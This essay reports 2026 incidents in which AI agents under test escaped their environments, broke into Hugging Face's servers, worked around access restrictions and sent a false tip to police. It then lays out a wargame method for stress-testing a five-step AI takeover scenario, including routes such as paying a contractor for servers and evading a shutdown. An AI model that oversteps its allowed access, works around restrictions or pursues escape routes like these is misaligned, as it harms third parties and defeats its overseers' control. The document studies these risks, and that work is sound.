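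### What the 2026 incidents add to the estimates

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents were taking a benchmark test of hacking skill, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They escaped that environment and went looking for the benchmark's answers.

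The incident bears most directly on step 3. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, which gave them computing power that their developer did not control. An author can no longer treat this ability as purely hypothetical. But the agents had been told to attack computer systems, and they held the servers only briefly. An author could now reasonably add "and keeps it for a week" to step 3, but should log the change in the dated record along with new odds.

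The incident gives little support to step 2, in which the agent breaks rules to keep running. OpenAI found that the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If step 2 had read "the agent acts outside its developer's intentions", the same events would have confirmed it.

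The evidence for step 4 is mixed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intruders and stopped them on its own systems.

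A sceptic who predicted that "someone" would stop the agents was right, but the victim acted first. These times are better evidence of how quickly companies notice a problem than a guess would be. They are weaker evidence of how long it would take to find an agent that was trying to survive, because seeking benchmark answers gave these agents no obvious reason to do so. Since people regained control without anything like an extreme cost, the incident provides no support for step 5.

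In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A faulty set-up had given the models internet access they should not have had. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had left each other messages and shared what they found. An author whose scenario requires several copies of an AI to cooperate can cite this as evidence that they can, though OpenAI's agents were cooperating on their tests.

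The rate of unsanctioned actions depends heavily on what the author counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that set-up could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. But Anthropic found only three incidents, involving six runs, when it scanned about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests for the cases it disclosed in July. That is about 0.004 per cent of the records.

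The two figures measure somewhat different things. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, whereas Anthropic scanned tests in which it thought Claude could have got online. Neither figure is the chance that an agent in ordinary use would break into something, because in both sets of tests the agents were asked to hack and ran without the usual safeguards. An author who puts 21 per cent into a chain should state all these conditions beside it.

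The rate also varies between models. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Passing such a check should therefore lower the odds at step 2 only a little.

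The October report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers behaviour on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form and getting round limits on access to data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. This is relevant to step 2 because an agent that will not accept an obstacle might also not accept being stopped. But getting round a restriction to finish a task is very different from resisting shutdown, and a direct test of shutdown would be much better evidence.

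One case in that report also concerns detection. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. The case shows that a small unintended action can go unnoticed for months, but it is little evidence of how fast people would notice an agent taking over servers.

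These incidents can also prompt new controls that make a repeat less likely. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, and the UK institute stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests. An author who raises the estimate for step 3 because agents reached outside computers should also consider whether the new controls would stop future agents from doing the same.

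Anthropic's September assessment is a good model for the record of changes. In July the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its written reasoning. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, the company concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. An author who had dismissed the incidents in July as simple mistakes would now have to reopen step 2 and enter the date and reason.

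## How would a stress test of one takeover scenario run?

An author writing the five steps chooses the moves for both sides, however careful the writing is. In a stress test, other people play the steps under rules the author accepted beforehand and cannot change. The game below is an illustration with invented players, estimates and dice rolls. Its procedure borrows from methods scientists use to test theories they disagree about.

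### Agreeing on the test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out such a plan for two rival theories of consciousness. It separates results that would clearly count against a theory from negative results that might only reflect the limits of the methods. A takeover test needs the same distinction, because the people playing the AI may lose through lack of imagination.

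*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which researchers with no commitment to either theory scanned 256 people. One theory had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the other had predicted lasting synchrony at the back. The researchers found neither, but they declined to name a winner and gave each theory's supporters space to interpret the results. They also pointed out that a theorist could give up the claim about brain regions and keep the mathematical core. A takeover scenario's author could similarly give up the contractor and keep the belief that a more capable AI would win. Lakatos would allow that, but the author could not then cite the test as support for the belief.

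The author and a sceptic sign a document listing the scenario's five steps, the odds of each, the result that would refute each, and the rules for changes and verdicts. They leave a dated copy with someone outside the project. Scientists call this preregistration. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* argues that when a theory's supporters and opponents negotiate the assumptions beforehand, it is harder for the researchers to pick convenient ones and for the opponents to dismiss the result.

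Scientists often depart from their registered plans, though. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a check of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52 per cent left out a registered hypothesis and 57 per cent added a new one. In another set of 201 articles, only 18 per cent of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration. Changing the plan can improve a study, as *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes, but readers need to know about the change. The takeover test therefore needs a named person to compare the final report with the deposited document, line by line.

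When the two sides design a test together, they can also agree on one because neither cares about it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, warns that compromise can lead to tests of peripheral predictions. To prevent this, the scenario's author marks the step they would least like to lose, the sceptic marks the one they most doubt, and the game has to include both.

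The sceptic then restates the scenario in its strongest form, and the author corrects the restatement until it is accurate. This step should stop the sceptic from spending the day attacking something the author never claimed. It comes from *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), which sets out a five-step template for disputes that no experiment can easily settle.

### What would change each person's mind

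Everyone involved also writes down a result that would change their mind and how much it would do so. The best evidence on how much people might change their minds comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

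The participants had looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The questions the worried group found most useful tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

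A one-day game is unlikely to change anyone's mind, and its organisers shouldn't judge it by whether it does. Even in ordinary science, adversaries seldom switch sides. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer. Nobody said that the results had favoured their opponent. The survey covered only projects that were finished or nearly finished, and collaborations that collapsed might look worse.

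A takeover test can aim for something more modest. McQueen and Müller count a collaboration as successful if the critic's objections force a revision of the theory, or if its defender answers them with a new, non-obvious argument. Either result would make a day of play worthwhile.

### Roles and starting conditions

The author hands over the scenario a week before play and answers written questions until the game starts. After that, the author and the sceptic who signed the agreement may watch but not adjudicate. Three people play Red, the AI. Four play Blue: the developer's head of security, two managers at the cloud company and a minister's adviser. The chair of the white cell recruits both teams, and an outside body pays them.

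The white cell has three adjudicators and a notetaker. One adjudicator thinks an AI takeover is likely, another thinks it far-fetched, and the chair has taken no public position. They settle uncertain actions by estimative probability, in which each adjudicator estimates the percentage chance of success and the action succeeds if a roll from 1 to 100 is no higher than the median estimate. But if the other two adjudicators disagree as expected, the chair's estimate will nearly always be the median, so the record has to include all three estimates.

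The game assumes that steps 1 and 2 have already happened, so the agent has internet access and is willing to break rules to keep running. Play can't test either step, because players who know they are in a takeover game would refuse to give the agent access, and Red has orders to escape. The game's findings about steps 3 to 5 therefore apply only if the first two steps have happened, and the author puts the probability of that at 48 per cent.

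The white cell runs a short rehearsal to check that each remaining step can both succeed and fail under the rules. Epstein recommends this kind of check for AI evaluations, where a test's set-up can push a system towards a behaviour that evaluators then report as the system's choice.

Play lasts six turns, each representing a week. Each order has a date and an hour, so that Blue doesn't lose a week to the length of a turn. After each turn, the players write the notes on intentions that Downes-Martin proposed. Burns and colleagues warn that survey questions can suggest options to players, so the form contains only open questions.

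### Requests for new abilities and powers

During play, either team may ask for something that the signed document does not mention. The white cell has three possible answers:

| Decision | When it applies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request contradicts a fact in the signed document, or the team can't specify what it wants and what could stop it | Play continues without it |
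| Accept at stated odds | The document's rules already allow it, or evidence from before the game supports it, and the other team could make the same kind of request | The adjudicators estimate the odds and roll |
| Log as a new version | The request is specific and possible, but has no support yet | Play continues without it, and the teams play the new version another day, with its own odds |

It is no disgrace for a scenario's author to log a new version. In McQueen and Müller's method, a defender who can't answer an objection with the theory's existing ideas concedes the point and publishes the revised theory as the result of the collaboration. But the new version doesn't erase the old version's result.

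### The AI side asks for a new ability

In the first week, Red's agent pays a contractor to open a cloud account and rent servers. The white cell asks whether the account will still be open after seven days. The adjudicator who fears a takeover writes 60 per cent, because the contractor is a real person with genuine papers. The one who thinks it far-fetched writes 25 per cent, because the payments staff review every large new account within a day. The chair writes 40 per cent. The dice show 71, so the cloud company closes the account.

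Red now asks for the agent to have a new ability to talk any reviewer into reversing a decision. The white cell refuses, because Blue would have no way to stop this. Red narrows the request to one conversation with one reviewer, which works one time in three and fails if the company asks a second reviewer to confirm. This version is specific enough to test, but the document lists only one assumed capability for this step, managing a paid helper for several weeks, and Red has no measurement of an AI persuading trained reviewers. The white cell logs the request as version 2.

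Red can still use the one appeal that the cloud company's rules, included in the signed document, allow any customer, so the contractor sends one. The white cell accepts the move, and the adjudicators put its chance of success at 5, 10 and 30 per cent. The adjudicator with the lowest estimate assumes that staff rarely reverse a closure, and the one with the highest assumes that a polite customer with real papers often gets a second chance. The dice show 64, which is above all three estimates, so the appeal fails.

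Step 3 has failed, so the white cell records a win for Blue. To test step 4, the white cell then restarts the game with the account already open, and the chair reminds the adjudicators to imagine an agent capable enough to have reached that step.

### The defenders order a shutdown

In the third week, the developer's staff notice payments for servers they don't recognise and raise the alarm. They know the copies are in one data centre but not on which machines. The minister's adviser writes an order: "The government shuts the data centre down tonight."

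The white cell applies the same procedure to this order. It asks who gives the order and under what power, and the adviser answers that there must be emergency powers. According to the signed document, only the cloud company's chief executive can close a site, and no law lets the government force a closure, so the white cell refuses the order. Blue may log a version in which such a law exists, and the teams would play it another day, as they would the version with Red's persuasive agent.

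Blue then asks the chief executive to close the site voluntarily for two days, long enough to wipe every server. Before ruling, the white cell tells Blue that the closure would cost the site's 4,000 customers $400 million in total, or about $50,000 each per day, and asks whether it still wants to go ahead. Blue confirms the request.

The adjudicator who fears a takeover gives the chief executive a 15 per cent chance of agreeing, because the company would be cutting off paying customers on another firm's suspicion. The one who thinks a takeover is far-fetched writes 50 per cent, because no company wants to be known for sheltering a rogue AI. The chair writes 30. The dice roll is 22, so the chief executive agrees, the site closes, and step 4 fails too.

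For the last turn, the white cell assumes that a copy is still running thirty days after the alarm. The question in step 5 is whether people can regain control without extreme cost, which the author and the sceptic had defined as more than $10 billion. Closing the site would cost $400 million, so there is no need to roll dice. Red objects that Blue knows which data centre to close only because that information was in the briefing.

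### Reviewing the rulings

The notetaker finds that the white cell issued 16 rulings and that the outcome depended on three of them. A second referee, who was not at the game and hasn't seen the first estimates, sets new odds for those three. The dice rolls stay the same.

| Question | White cell's odds | Roll | Result | Second referee's odds | Result with those odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the account stay open? | 40% | 71 | No | 45% | No |
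| Does the appeal succeed? | 10% | 64 | No | 15% | No |
| Does the chief executive agree? | 30% | 22 | Yes | 20% | No |

Blue no longer succeeds at step 4 under the second referee. If the chief executive had refused, Blue would have needed another plan, and nobody knows whether it would have worked.

Step 3 had the same result twice, but that is weaker evidence than the odds, because a roll of 71 provides no information about cloud companies. By the white cell's odds, Red had a 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46 chance of getting the servers. By the second referee's, it had a 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.15 chance, or about 0.53. The author had written 0.5, and the game gives no reason to change that number.

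To test Red's objection about the data centre, the teams return for half a day and replay the last turn, changing only what Blue knows. This time the copies could be in any of 30 data centres of the same size. Closing all of them would cost 30 × $400 million, or $12 billion, which is over the agreed limit of $10 billion. The result changes at 25 sites, where the cost equals the limit. The author had not considered how far defenders could narrow the search, and lowers the probability of step 5 from 0.4 to 0.25. The chance of the whole scenario falls from 4.8 to 3.0 per cent.

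### The verdicts

The white cell applies these rules, which the author and the sceptic signed before play:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Step refuted | A measurement produces the result that the author had named as defeating the step |
| Scenario weakened | Play exposes a condition that the author had left out, and including it cuts the total by at least a quarter |
| Scenario survived | Every step in play had a fair chance to fail, no measurement refuted one, the total fell by less than a quarter, and a second referee's rulings lead to the same conclusion |
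| Test uninformative | The conclusion changes with the referee, depends on odds that nobody has measured, or concerns a step that could not have failed |

If a step is refuted, the version of the scenario that depends on it fails, and its author has to drop the scenario or log another route. The game alone can rarely refute a step, because most of its odds are opinions. But if the cloud company ran the test with harmless accounts and caught 18 of the 20 accounts, the result would refute the contractor route, even if Red had won every roll in the game.

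In the illustration, the test was uninformative about steps 3 and 4. It weakened the scenario as a whole, because the missing condition at step 5 cut the total by more than a third. This verdict depends on the cost figures and the author's new estimate, but not on any of the dice. If the author had refused to lower the number, the report would have printed the author's and the sceptic's estimates side by side, much as Ferrante and colleagues printed the rival interpretations.

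The written conclusion might be that people can still regain control for less than $10 billion from an agent that has internet access, breaks rules to keep running and survives a thirty-day search, provided they can narrow its location to fewer than 25 data centres. The caveats would be that the costs are estimates and that the game did not measure how likely an agent is to get that far. It would be wrong to announce that AI takeover has a 3 per cent chance, or that defenders beat the AI by two steps to none. The next test should be a drill in which a cloud company tries to find a harmless program and counts the sites it can't rule out.

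### The cost, and a version for three people

The full test needs 14 people and about 39 working days between them. This is a rough budget:

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Author, sceptic and chair write and sign the document | 9 |
| White cell rehearses | 2 |
| Thirteen people attend the day of play | 13 |
| Both teams and the white cell replay one turn | 5.5 |
| Second referee rules again | 1 |
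| Notetaker and chair analyse the log and write the report | 6 |
| Author and sceptic write replies | 2 |

By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours and its worried participants a median of 31. If the averages were close to those medians, the 22 people spent about 150 working days in total. The budget above is probably too low for a first attempt, since the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned mostly found adversarial collaborations harder than their usual projects, with long arguments over methods. The budget also leaves out the account test and the search drill, which the cloud company would have to run.

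An author with no budget can run a smaller version in one day with two critics, one who finds takeover plausible and one who doubts it. Before they meet, each critic writes down odds for the five steps and a result that would change their mind, and all three email their notes to a friend who keeps the dated copies. The doubtful critic then restates the scenario until the author accepts the wording.

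The author and two critics play only the two steps on which their odds differ most. In the first, the author plays the AI, one critic plays the defenders, and the other critic rules on each action and on any request for something new, using the same three decisions. The critics swap roles for the second step. At the end, each critic sets odds for the other's rulings that the outcome depended on, before seeing the original odds.

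The weak point of this version is that the author plays Red and has an incentive to ask for rescues. The critics can partly offset this bias by counting the requests. If the author needs four new abilities to get through one step, the critics should put that number at the top of their report.
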